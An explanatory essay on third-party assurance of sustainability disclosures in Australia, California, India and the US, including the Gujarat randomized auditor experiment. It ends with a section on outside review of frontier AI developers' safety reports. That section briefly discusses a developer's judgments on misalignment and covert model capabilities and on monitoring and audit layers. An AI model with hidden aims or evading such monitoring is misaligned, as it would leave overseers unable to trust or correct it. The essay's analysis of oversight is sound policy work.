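Emissions from the use of a product are even harder to verify. When a carmaker reports its Scope 3 emissions for a year, it normally includes the fuel that drivers will burn over the lifetimes of the cars it sold that year. Most of the figure is therefore a forecast based on how far people will drive, even though it looks like a measurement of the past year.

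## Staged assurance requirements in Australia, California and India

The EU put off deciding when to move to reasonable assurance, then cancelled the move. Australia and California wrote dates for reasonable assurance into law. India's securities regulator skipped limited assurance and required reasonable assurance, but only on a short list of indicators and only from the largest listed companies.

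### Australia

Australia's Corporations Act requires large companies to publish a sustainability report alongside their annual accounts. The report currently covers only climate, but the government can add other environmental topics. The Act requires an audit of the whole report for financial years starting on or after 1 July 2030. The Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which writes the country's auditing standards, sets the assurance requirements for earlier years.

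The AUASB's *Australian Standard on Sustainability Assurance ASSA 5010* (2025) sets out Australia's timetable. Companies enter in three groups, starting with the largest companies. Australian law calls limited assurance a "review" and reasonable assurance an "audit".

| Reporting year | Assurance | Group 1: financial years starting | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Limited, on selected disclosures | January 2025 to June 2026 | July 2026 to June 2027 | July 2027 to June 2028 |
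| Second | Limited, on everything | July 2026 to June 2027 | July 2027 to June 2028 | July 2028 to June 2029 |
| Third | Limited, on everything | July 2027 to June 2028 | July 2028 to June 2029 | July 2029 to June 2030 |
| Fourth and later | Reasonable, on everything | From July 2028 | From July 2029 | From July 2030 |

In the first year, the auditor reviews the company's disclosures about its climate governance, the climate risks and opportunities it has identified, and its Scope 1 and 2 emissions. If the company states that it has no material climate risks, the auditor reviews that claim too. The auditor does not review the remaining disclosures until the second year. These include Scope 3 emissions, targets, transition plans and scenario analysis, in which a company assesses how its business would cope with different climate futures.

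A Group 1 company whose financial year is the calendar year is in the first stage for two financial years, 2025 and 2026. It has to report Scope 3 emissions for 2026, but it doesn't need assurance on Scope 3 until the 2027 financial year. It first needs reasonable assurance for 2029, in a report due out in 2030.

Assurance of forward-looking information therefore starts later than assurance of past emissions but eventually reaches the same level. From the fourth year, the auditor must give a positive conclusion on a transition plan as well as on last year's fuel use. Auditors will work under ASSA 5000, the Australian version of ISSA 5000, so the conclusion will cover how the company prepared its plan, not whether the company will carry it out.

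If a report contains no transition plan or target, ASSA 5010 also requires the auditor to first find out whether the company has one that it should have disclosed. Otherwise, a company could keep a weak plan from the auditor by leaving it out of the report.

Late in 2025, the AUASB consulted on two possible changes to the timetable. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2025) responded that Australia was among the first countries to require reasonable assurance on this kind of disclosure, and that directors, companies and auditors had significant work to do before they could comply. That December, the AUASB amended only the standard's definitions and its diagram of the phases, and left unchanged the paragraphs that set the level of assurance for each reporting year.

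#### Protection from private lawsuits

The Corporations Act also temporarily protects companies from private lawsuits over some of their statements. For financial years that start in 2025, 2026 or 2027, the protection covers statements about Scope 3 emissions, scenario analysis and transition plans. For years that start in 2025, it also covers other forward-looking statements about climate. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, can still take a company to court over a protected statement, and criminal law still applies.

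A calendar-year company in Group 1 publishes its transition plan for 2025 and 2026 without compulsory assurance, and investors can't sue over it, so ASIC is the main outside check. Oversight improves later because the protection from investor lawsuits ends before reasonable assurance begins. When an auditor gives a positive conclusion on a plan, investors will be able to sue the company over it.

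#### The first reports

The consulting firm Finity reviewed 26 of the first mandatory reports. According to Eco News' *Australia's first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds* (2026), 24 of the companies went beyond the minimum requirements for scenario analysis, and 70 percent used three or more scenarios. But they rarely published the detailed findings, even though they had evidently done the analysis and the protection from lawsuits was at its widest. They may have worried about ASIC, competitors or being held to their statements once the protection expired.

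ASIC reached a similar view after reviewing 40 sustainability reports. It found that the quality of climate disclosure had improved but forward-looking disclosure still lagged (Cueto, *Insurers face gaps in climate metrics*, 2026). ASIC also published eight actions for companies drafting their reports (International Adviser, *ASIC publishes eight key actions for organisations drafting sustainability reports*, 2026). Forward-looking disclosures may have lagged because most didn't need assurance in the first year, or because they are the hardest to write, and the review can't separate the two explanations. The second-year reports should be more informative because auditors have to review everything in them.

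More than half of the Group 1 companies and their assurers brought in outside experts, according to the University of Sydney's *Climate reporting drives firms to build capability and seek external expertise* (2026), a summary of two research reports. The researchers suspect that some of the smaller companies in Groups 2 and 3 underestimate how much preparation they need. These companies will have the same three years before they need reasonable assurance, but probably fewer staff.

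### California

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, usually called SB 253, covers US companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that do business in the state, whether or not they are listed. It is narrower than the Australian law because it asks only for greenhouse gas emissions, calculated under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act*, contains these dates:

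| Emissions | First report | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 | 2026 | From 2026 | From 2030 |
| Scope 3 | 2027 | From 2030 | No date |

Assurers need significant experience with greenhouse gas emissions, the competence to follow professional standards, and independence from the company, but they don't have to be accountants. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), must review these qualifications in 2029, just before the higher level of assurance begins.

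The law treats Scope 3 more leniently. Until 2030, CARB can penalise a company over Scope 3 only for failing to file. It can never penalise a Scope 3 misstatement that the company made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The maximum penalty for all breaches of the law together is $500,000 a year, which is 0.05 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. A large company could easily pay that, so compliance probably depends more on reputation and on companies' habit of obeying the law.

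#### The first reporting year

SB 253's reporting and assurance duties take effect only through regulations that the legislators instructed CARB to write. The original deadline for the regulations was 1 January 2025. A later bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 219* (2024), moved it to 1 July 2025 but kept the dates for assurance. CARB's first regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), more than 15 months after the extended deadline.

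In December 2024, CARB announced that it would not penalise companies for incomplete first reports. The announcement irritated lawmakers and raised the prospect of oversight hearings, according to *CARB Will Not Fully Enforce California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (Bledsoe, Buffa and colleagues, 2025).

*California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), CARB's guidance for the first year, allowed companies to submit Scope 1 and 2 figures that they already had or were already collecting in December 2024, with or without assurance. A company that had neither been collecting data nor planned to could send a letter explaining this instead. For emissions from purchased electricity, companies could choose among credible sets of emission factors, partly because the US Environmental Protection Agency had not released its usual update on time.

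Companies had also worried that there were too few assurers. Morgan Lewis' *California Air Resources Board Approves Initial Regulations for Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that commenters who expected a bottleneck asked for a later deadline. In June 2026, CARB moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November (Deloitte, *California Climate Legislation Update*).

Mandatory limited assurance will therefore start in 2027, a year later than the date in the statute. According to Fenwick's *Key Takeaways CARB March 23 Public Workshop California Climate Disclosures*, CARB confirmed this at a workshop in March and said that its current rulemaking did not cover the 2030 requirements. Companies know from the statute that reasonable assurance is coming, but they do not yet know what CARB will require.

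CARB has proposed accepting any of five sets of assurance standards, which Fenwick's *CARB Previews 2027 SB 253 Reporting Rules and Confirms Delayed 2026 Deadline* lists:

- AA1000AS, a standard for sustainability assurance
- the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants
- ISAE 3410 together with ISAE 3000, for engagements that begin before 15 December 2026
- ISSA 5000, for engagements that begin on or after that date
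- ISO 14064-3, with additional accreditation requirements

SB 253 requires CARB to ensure that there are enough assurers and that companies don't have to hire several of them. Accepting five standards helps with both, because engineers and accountants can each work under the rules they know, and a company's existing auditor can do the job. However, it also makes assurance reports harder to compare. Limited assurance already covers a wide range of effort under a single standard, and California may end up with a different range for each of the five. The proposal would at least require each report to name the standard and level of assurance used.

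#### The constitutional challenge

In 2024, business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce sued to block SB 253 and SB 261, a related law that requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. They argued, among other things, that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A district court refused to block either law in August 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the case.

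The appeals court ruled on 9 November 2026, the day before the first SB 253 reports were due. The judges were divided, and they decided only which claims would probably succeed at trial. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how the majority treated each kind of disclosure:

- **Scope 1 and 2 emissions** are factual information about a company's own operations, and they matter to people who invest in it. The state can probably require companies to disclose them.
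- **Scope 3 emissions** come from the conduct of many other businesses and people. The majority found their link to investment decisions "too attenuated", so this requirement is probably unconstitutional.
- **Climate-related financial risks** under SB 261 would make companies answer what the majority called "a speculative and contested policy question". The whole of that law is probably unconstitutional.

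This is close to the distinction assurers draw between past facts and statements about the future, but it isn't the same. The majority objected to Scope 3 because the emissions belong to others, not because they are hard to estimate. Under that reasoning, a state could still require a company to report its own methane leaks, even if the estimate were very uncertain. SB 261 is the clearer warning for anyone who wants forward-looking reports assured, because a US court may strike down the duty to make such statements before the question of assuring them comes up.

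The remaining risk for SB 253 is that the district court could find Scope 3 inseparable from the rest of the law, which would also invalidate the Scope 1 and 2 requirements, including assurance. Under the law's severability clause, if one provision is invalid, the others survive where they can work without it. Scope 1 and 2 reporting evidently can, since companies have just done it without Scope 3. WilmerHale still considered the question open and expected further appeals.

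### The US federal rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a national climate rule in March 2024 that also phased in assurance. The largest listed companies would have needed limited assurance on material Scope 1 and 2 emissions from the 2029 financial year, and reasonable assurance from 2033. No company ever had to comply with the rule, which the SEC suspended within a month because of lawsuits and later stopped defending. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again, according to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation*. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule (Orrick's *SEC proposes rescission of 2024 climate-related disclosure rules*, 2026). Some commissioners believed that it went beyond the SEC's powers, according to Ballotpedia's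 *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule*. When public comments closed on 3 August, no court had decided whether the rule was lawful (One Stop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update*, 2026).

### India

Large listed companies in India publish a yearly Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report (BRSR). In July 2023, the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), selected a smaller set of key indicators, called BRSR Core, and required reasonable assurance on them. The indicators are mostly figures for the past year, such as emissions, water use and workplace injuries.

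SEBI staged the requirement by size of company instead of by level of assurance. KPMG's *Emerging trends in BRSR reporting by listed companies* (2026) gives the schedule, in which companies rank by market value:

| Financial year | Listed companies covered |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Top 150 |
| 2024–25 | Top 250 |
| 2025–26 | Top 500 |
| 2026–27 | Top 1,000 |

SEBI (2023) made a company's board responsible for choosing an assurer with the expertise for reasonable assurance. It also prohibited conflicts of interest, so an assurer could not, for example, sell consulting services to the same company. Data about suppliers and customers was subject only to limited assurance, which was due to start in 2025–26 on a "comply or explain" basis, meaning a company could skip it if it gave its reasons.

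BRSR Core's narrow scope made this bold start more practical. An assurer can trace water use to meters and injuries to site records, and doesn't have to reach a positive conclusion on a transition plan. But users learn nothing from the assurance about the company's plans or how it chose its material topics.

#### "Assessment or assurance"

SEBI's board decided on 18 December 2024 to let companies choose between an "assessment" and assurance, according to the circular text on TaxTMI. The change took effect in March 2025, a few days before the end of the second financial year under the requirement. An assessment follows standards from the Industry Standards Forum, which consists of three business associations and works under the stock exchanges and SEBI.

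SEBI's circular *Measures to facilitate ease of doing business* (2025) gives its general aim in its title. More specifically, according to One Stop ESG, a sustainability news site, SEBI changed the wording because "assurance" had come to imply that only one profession could sign off, which pushed up the cost. Tax Management India's *SEBI Eases ESG Compliance* (2025) similarly says the new wording makes the check "profession-agnostic".

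It is reasonable to open the work to engineers and environmental specialists, as California does, but SEBI didn't need a new kind of check to do so. Under its 2023 circular, assurance providers needed expertise and independence but didn't have to be accountants, so SEBI could have told companies plainly that other professions could provide reasonable assurance.

The new option also weakens the requirement in ways unrelated to professions. Reasonable assurance has an established meaning, but readers must look up the forum's standards to know what an assessment requires. The business associations behind those standards represent companies that must undergo the assessment, so they have an interest in making it lenient. SEBI's oversight of the forum reduces this problem only if SEBI is willing to insist on stricter standards than the associations want.

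SEBI loosened the rules on supplier and customer disclosures at the same time. According to TaxGuru (2025), it made the disclosures voluntary, delayed them by a year, and limited them to business partners that each account for at least 2 percent of the company's purchases or sales. A company with many small suppliers may therefore have very little to report.

### How firm each path is

Australia's final date is the hardest to change because it is in an Act of Parliament. The Act doesn't require an audit until July 2030, but the AUASB chose to start two years earlier for Group 1 and one year earlier for Group 2. The AUASB could therefore postpone these earlier starts without a new law. Parliament keeps some control because the AUASB's standards are legal instruments that Parliament can disallow (AUASB, 2025).

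California's dates are also in a statute, and legislators have amended it twice without changing them. The first date still slipped because the regulator, CARB, didn't enforce it. CARB could delay reasonable assurance in the same way, by writing the regulation late or enforcing the requirement leniently in 2030. Abandoning the step altogether would be harder, because CARB's duty to require it doesn't depend on a feasibility finding, whereas the EU's step did.

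India's requirement rested on listing rules and a circular from the regulator, SEBI, which softened it after about 20 months without a vote in parliament. The freedom to act alone also had the advantage of letting SEBI start early. The top 150 Indian companies had to obtain reasonable assurance for 2023–24, at least four years before any Australian company will have to.

Statutes look like the safer basis, but so far none of these jurisdictions has made companies move from limited to reasonable assurance. Australia's Group 1 companies are due to be the first, for financial years starting from July 2028. Only Australia's regime will require reasonable assurance on targets and transition plans, which SB 253 and BRSR Core leave out. If auditors can't give positive conclusions on such plans, the AUASB can give Groups 1 and 2 more time, but only Parliament can change the requirement for 2030.

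## Who chooses and pays the assurer: evidence from the United States and Gujarat

In the regimes described so far, a company generally chooses and pays its own assurer. An assurer that qualifies its conclusion may therefore lose next year's work to a more lenient competitor. The usual defence is that a lenient assurer's conclusions would soon be worthless, because nobody would trust them.

### The voluntary market in the United States

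American companies have mostly been free to decide whether to buy assurance, from whom, and on which figures. In *ESG Assurance in the United States*, Gipper, Ross and Shi (2025) studied the choices S&P 500 companies made from 2010 to 2020. They collected about 4,000 environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports from 750 companies (the index's membership changes over time). According to Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*, research assistants recorded by hand how the companies treated 11 metrics, from greenhouse gas emissions to the make-up of the workforce.

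In 2010, 38 percent of the companies published a report, and 16 percent had assurance on at least part of one. By 2020, the figures were 76 and 46 percent. The share of reporting companies with some assurance therefore rose from about two in five to about three in five.

Companies with "some" assurance may have it on only a few metrics. *What Explains the Rise of ESG Assurance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a summary by the study's authors, reports that the assured share of metrics stayed roughly constant in the second half of the decade because companies were also reporting more metrics. *Sustainability Assurance* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2025) cites more recent figures from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. In 2023, about three quarters of the S&P 500 companies with assurance had it only on greenhouse gas metrics, or on those and at most three others.

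Financial auditors did only about 20 percent of the work throughout the decade, and engineering and consulting firms did the rest. Shi later put the auditors' share at 25 to 30 percent in an interview with UW News, *The growing trend of environmental, social and governance assurances in corporate America* (2024). The engineering and consulting firms know more about emissions than most accountants do, but they follow different procedures, and Shi mentions a debate about their independence. Rules can change this mix quickly. In Turkey, audit firms' share of assurance reports rose from 54 to 95 percent in 2024, the year the country adopted international sustainability reporting standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves but obstacles remain*.

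Most of the engagements provided only limited assurance, but readers could not always tell. Some assurers used words such as "moderate" instead of the two standard terms, or didn't specify a level. In 2020, about one in five companies didn't publish the assurance report alongside their disclosures.

Gipper, Ross and Shi found that companies bought assurance mainly because they had adopted a reporting framework or because their peers had bought it, and that the companies' own characteristics played only a minor role. A framework helps an assurer by supplying criteria for judging the report. But a company that wants assurance mainly to keep up with its competitors has little reason to pay for a demanding assurer.

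Companies can stop doing what they do voluntarily. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) found that sustainability reporting among S&P 500 companies fell by 6.8 percentage points for the 2024 financial year, the first decline in four years of tracking.

### Whether assurance makes the figures better

Companies with assurance also had better disclosures, higher ESG ratings and more institutional investors. Assurance may not be the reason, because a company that takes its reporting seriously would probably do well on all three measures anyway and be more likely to hire an assurer.

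Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024) came closer to identifying the cause in *Carbon Accounting Quality*. They predicted each company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions from its industry and production, and treated a large gap between predicted and reported emissions as a sign of poor accounting. On this measure, assurance was associated with a 26 percent improvement in quality for Scope 1 and 34 percent for Scope 2.

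Three findings make it more likely that assurance caused the improvement. The improvement appeared only in the scope that the assurer had checked, it was larger when the assurance was more thorough, and it was unrelated to the quality of the company's financial reporting. If conscientious companies simply did everything better, Scope 2 figures should have been better even when the assurer had checked only Scope 1. But companies may choose to have their best-measured figures assured, which would produce the same pattern.

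Mandatory assurance helps with this problem because companies can't choose whether to have it. France, Italy and Spain required assurance when they applied the EU reporting directive that preceded the CSRD, and most other member states did not. Gipper and colleagues found that carbon accounting improved within companies in those three countries after the rules took effect. This is the best of the three pieces of evidence, although something else could have changed in those countries at about the same time and caused the improvement.

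All of these results depend on whether a figure's closeness to a prediction is a good measure of its accuracy. A steelmaker with unusually clean furnaces would seem to report inaccurately even if its figures were correct. An assurer who questions any figure far from the industry norm could also push companies to report figures closer to the norm without making them more accurate. The researchers also found that assurance led companies to leave out fewer emission sources and correct earlier errors, which eases this worry somewhat.

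Another study examined whether companies tend to overstate or understate their emissions. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon used about 20,000 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2021, according to a summary in Foundation for Auditing Research's *Assurance on Sustainability* (2025). Companies with assurance reported emissions per unit of activity that were 9.5 percent higher than those of similar companies without it, and later cut them by 3.3 percent. Assurers may find boilers and vehicles that the company had forgotten, or companies planning to cut their emissions may buy assurance so that people will believe the cuts. The study can't separate these explanations, but if unassured companies are understating their emissions, investors who avoid companies with high reported figures may be avoiding those that report more accurately.

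Assurance that a company buys for itself therefore seems to have some value, at least for Scope 1 and 2 emissions. These studies don't show how much better assurance would be if someone else chose the assurer, because companies almost always choose their own.

### How far reputation disciplines assurers

Legal scholars call auditors, credit rating agencies and similar intermediaries "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper in effect lends its reputation to a client's claims. It should refuse to vouch for false claims, because a reputation is hard to build and easy to lose. Enriques and colleagues argue that the risk of losing their reputation disciplines sustainability assurers less than it does financial auditors. Their argument is about investors, whom they treat as the main users of assurance.

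Enriques and colleagues begin with the "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from feeling that they have contributed to something good. An investor who buys shares in a green company can enjoy this feeling as long as she doesn't discover that the company's claims are false, so she has a reason not to check them. They cite research showing that investors will pay substantially more for an investment with some environmental impact, but hardly any more if the impact is larger.

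That only partly supports the point. Someone who doesn't much care how many trees an investment saves may still mind being lied to about it. Professional fund managers presumably feel less of a warm glow than their clients, though they may still market it to them. Journalists, campaign groups and competitors have no warm glow to protect and can gain from exposing a false claim. What they publish can damage an assurer even if no investor ever checked its work.

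Users also can't easily verify sustainability claims. To judge whether a net-zero target is strict enough, for example, they have to decide what share of the world's emissions the company is entitled to, and the accepted methods give very different answers. I expect most investors would give up trying to check the claim at that point.

But investors can't check a set of accounts either, since they can't count the company's stock. They usually learn about a bad audit when the company runs out of money or has to restate its profits. A false claim about a wetland may never come to light, which is probably the more important difference.

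Finally, a false claim may cost investors nothing. Suppose a factory's waste water kills fish downstream and no law makes the company pay for it. Investors who relied on an assured statement that the water was clean have lost no money. If the company had understated the risk of a flood at the factory, investors would have paid too much for its shares and had reason to blame the assurer. Enriques and colleagues conclude that reputation might work as well for assurers as it does for financial auditors only when a claim is easy to verify and would lose investors money if it were false.

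This last point holds up best, but it's unclear how much information it covers. The authors assume that some harms have no financial consequences for the company, but don't say how common these harms are. A harm can also become expensive later, if the government introduces a fine or the fishermen sue. To the objection that a company's share price would fall if someone exposed its false claim, the authors answer that investors have little reason to punish a falsehood that doesn't affect profits, and that somebody has to prove it first. Still, investors have some reason to react, because a company that lies about fish may also be lying about its debts.

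Enriques and colleagues don't have the data for a direct test, which would compare how often assurers approve false sustainability claims and false financial claims. They cite earlier research that found comparatively many errors in assured sustainability reports. Weak discipline of assurers could explain those errors, but so could immature data systems. Financial auditing is also a modest benchmark, because reputation didn't prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. After those scandals, the United States put auditors under a public oversight board.

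In the EU, the assurer is usually the company's financial auditor. A large audit firm has a more valuable reputation to protect than a small consultancy, which could make it stricter, but it would also lose more if it upset the client, which could make it more lenient.

### Liability, oversight and other remedies

Lawsuits could in principle make up for weak reputational discipline. US law applies its strictest liability for false statements to documents companies file when they sell securities, but most sustainability claims appear elsewhere. To win a suit over those claims, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that the claim mattered to a reasonable investor. Enriques and colleagues say that EU member states have traditionally underenforced disclosure rules.

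Suing the assurer is also harder when the harm falls on outsiders. The investors have lost nothing, and it's hard to say who the victims are or how much the assurer owes them. For financially important claims, the authors think liability would add little, because investors already have better information than a court. That seems to underestimate liability, because even if investors learn to avoid a careless assurer next time, the lost business could cost the assurer much less than its mistake cost them.

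Enriques and colleagues think the case for public rules and oversight is stronger on matters such as biodiversity, where a regulator may know more than investors do. The CSRD already extends the EU's inspections of audit work to sustainability assurance, but the first efforts were small, with the Irish regulator inspecting seven engagements.

Enriques and colleagues' most unusual proposal is the "regulatory licence", a legal benefit that a company gets only if a gatekeeper certifies it. Credit ratings are the notorious example, because banks could hold less capital against highly rated assets, so rating agencies could profit by selling high ratings instead of accurate ones. Enriques and colleagues accept this criticism for financial markets, where a licence replaces investors' scrutiny. They argue that where investors weren't scrutinising anything, a licence has little scrutiny to replace,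 and the assurer would have to protect its reputation with the regulator instead of with investors. This works only if the regulator can recognise a false certificate and is willing to withdraw the licence.

Similarly, in the EU carbon market, a plant without a satisfactory verification report has to accept the authority's own high estimate of its emissions.

The authors also suggest subsidising non-profit assurers, which still need clients but have less to gain from cutting corners because they can't distribute profits. They would require assurers to disclose their reports, the standards they used and the level of assurance. Disclosure costs little and is hard to object to, but it helps only readers who want to look, and the warm-glow argument implies that many don't.

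These remedies all let the company choose its assurer. The evidence on what happens when someone else chooses comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

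The existing rules already included reasonable safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

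The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Existing system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average payment | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
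| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, or backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

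Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, but 59 percent were over it in the backchecks. Auditors placed 73 percent of their readings just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while only 19 percent of the backchecks fell in that range. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

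Across all pollutants, the new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The drop can't be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new arrangement than at the comparison plants. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were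 real.

This pattern matches how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 percent of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of those against plants that were less than 50 percent over. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to bring such severe penalties on a plant slightly over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They caution that two years is a short time and that auditors and backcheckers might eventually have colluded.

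#### Which part of the package worked

The researchers tested all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new arrangement, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

There are also good reasons to think the parts depended on each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest one shouldn't expect an 80 percent reduction. With higher pay but no backchecks, auditors could have kept the money without taking the measurements. With backchecks alone, plants would still have looked for lenient auditors. And if the researchers had assigned auditors at random but paid them too little to take the measurements, the auditors would still have had to invent them.

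A companion study by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but this was not enough to prevent false reports on more than a quarter of readings.

### Disclosures that depend on judgment

The backchecks worked because engineers could repeat the auditors' measurements. If an auditor had reported 140 milligrams of dust and an engineer found 300 at the same chimney ten days later, the auditor's report was probably wrong. A double materiality assessment can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct list of topics.

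A bonus for agreement could even do harm. An assurer paid to match a second assurer's conclusion would try to guess that conclusion, and the safest guess is usually the conventional one. Both could then approve the same weak assessment and collect the bonus.

Random assignment and central payment can be used even when there is no correct answer to check the assurer's conclusion against. They remove the assurer's reason to please the client, which should matter at least as much for judgments as for measurements, because a slightly generous judgment is much harder to catch than an invented number. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to this idea but didn't test it. Its auditors often seem to have skipped the work altogether, which is a different problem from that of a large accounting firm that inspects documents for weeks.

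Assignment would also cost more for a multinational than for a textile plant, because a new assurer has to learn how the company works and where its data comes from. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years at a time may be better in such cases. The assurer would then know the client well enough to ask good questions, and the client still couldn't dismiss it for asking them.

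Many disclosures that depend heavily on judgment also contain facts that a second team could recheck. For a net-zero target, the team could look up the baseline and the board's approvals again, and check whether the first assurer had seen the documents it listed.

Even honest assurance might not change what companies do. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because they could lose their electricity after a truthful report. A company that truthfully reports a weak transition plan usually faces no comparable penalty, so it may keep the plan.

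## Outside review of frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

Frontier AI developers publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low.

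### Facts, estimates, judgments and forecasts

Two risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026 contain all the kinds of statement that make sustainability reports hard to assure. For the February report, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about the abilities of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The number and content of the replies are past facts, which an outsider with access to the replies could check. The employees also had to forecast whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In the August report, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. That speed-up has a true value, but nobody can rerun the year without AI to measure it.

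The reports' main conclusions are judgments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. All eight are judgments, including "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and "threat modeling is sufficient". Facts about tests and monitoring support these claims, but a reader could accept all the facts and still reject the claims.

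A company preparing a sustainability statement makes a large judgment at the start, when it decides which topics are material, and many of the disclosures that follow are measurements or estimates. The largest judgment in a risk report comes at the end and is what readers most want to know, so an assurer who checked only the facts and estimates would miss it.

A safety framework consists largely of promises, so it is mostly forward-looking. Reviewers can also use it as the criteria for checking what the developer later does, but developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued version 3.2 of its framework on 29 April 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer has to establish which version applied when,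 much as an assurer has to notice when a company changes the base year of its emissions target.

### What laws and public commitments require

California enacted SB 53, which is separate from its emissions disclosure law, SB 253, in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state has to detect them without an assurer's help. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before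 passing the bill.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act also lets developers decide how much outside review to buy.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information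 security.

These evaluators test the model, whereas an assurer would check what the developer reports about it. The Code covers assurance separately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't require an external provider, so a developer can use its own staff.

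The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to requiring an audit, although it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the six companies behind it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control in the two-page text of 29 September 2026:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are
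- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same question
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

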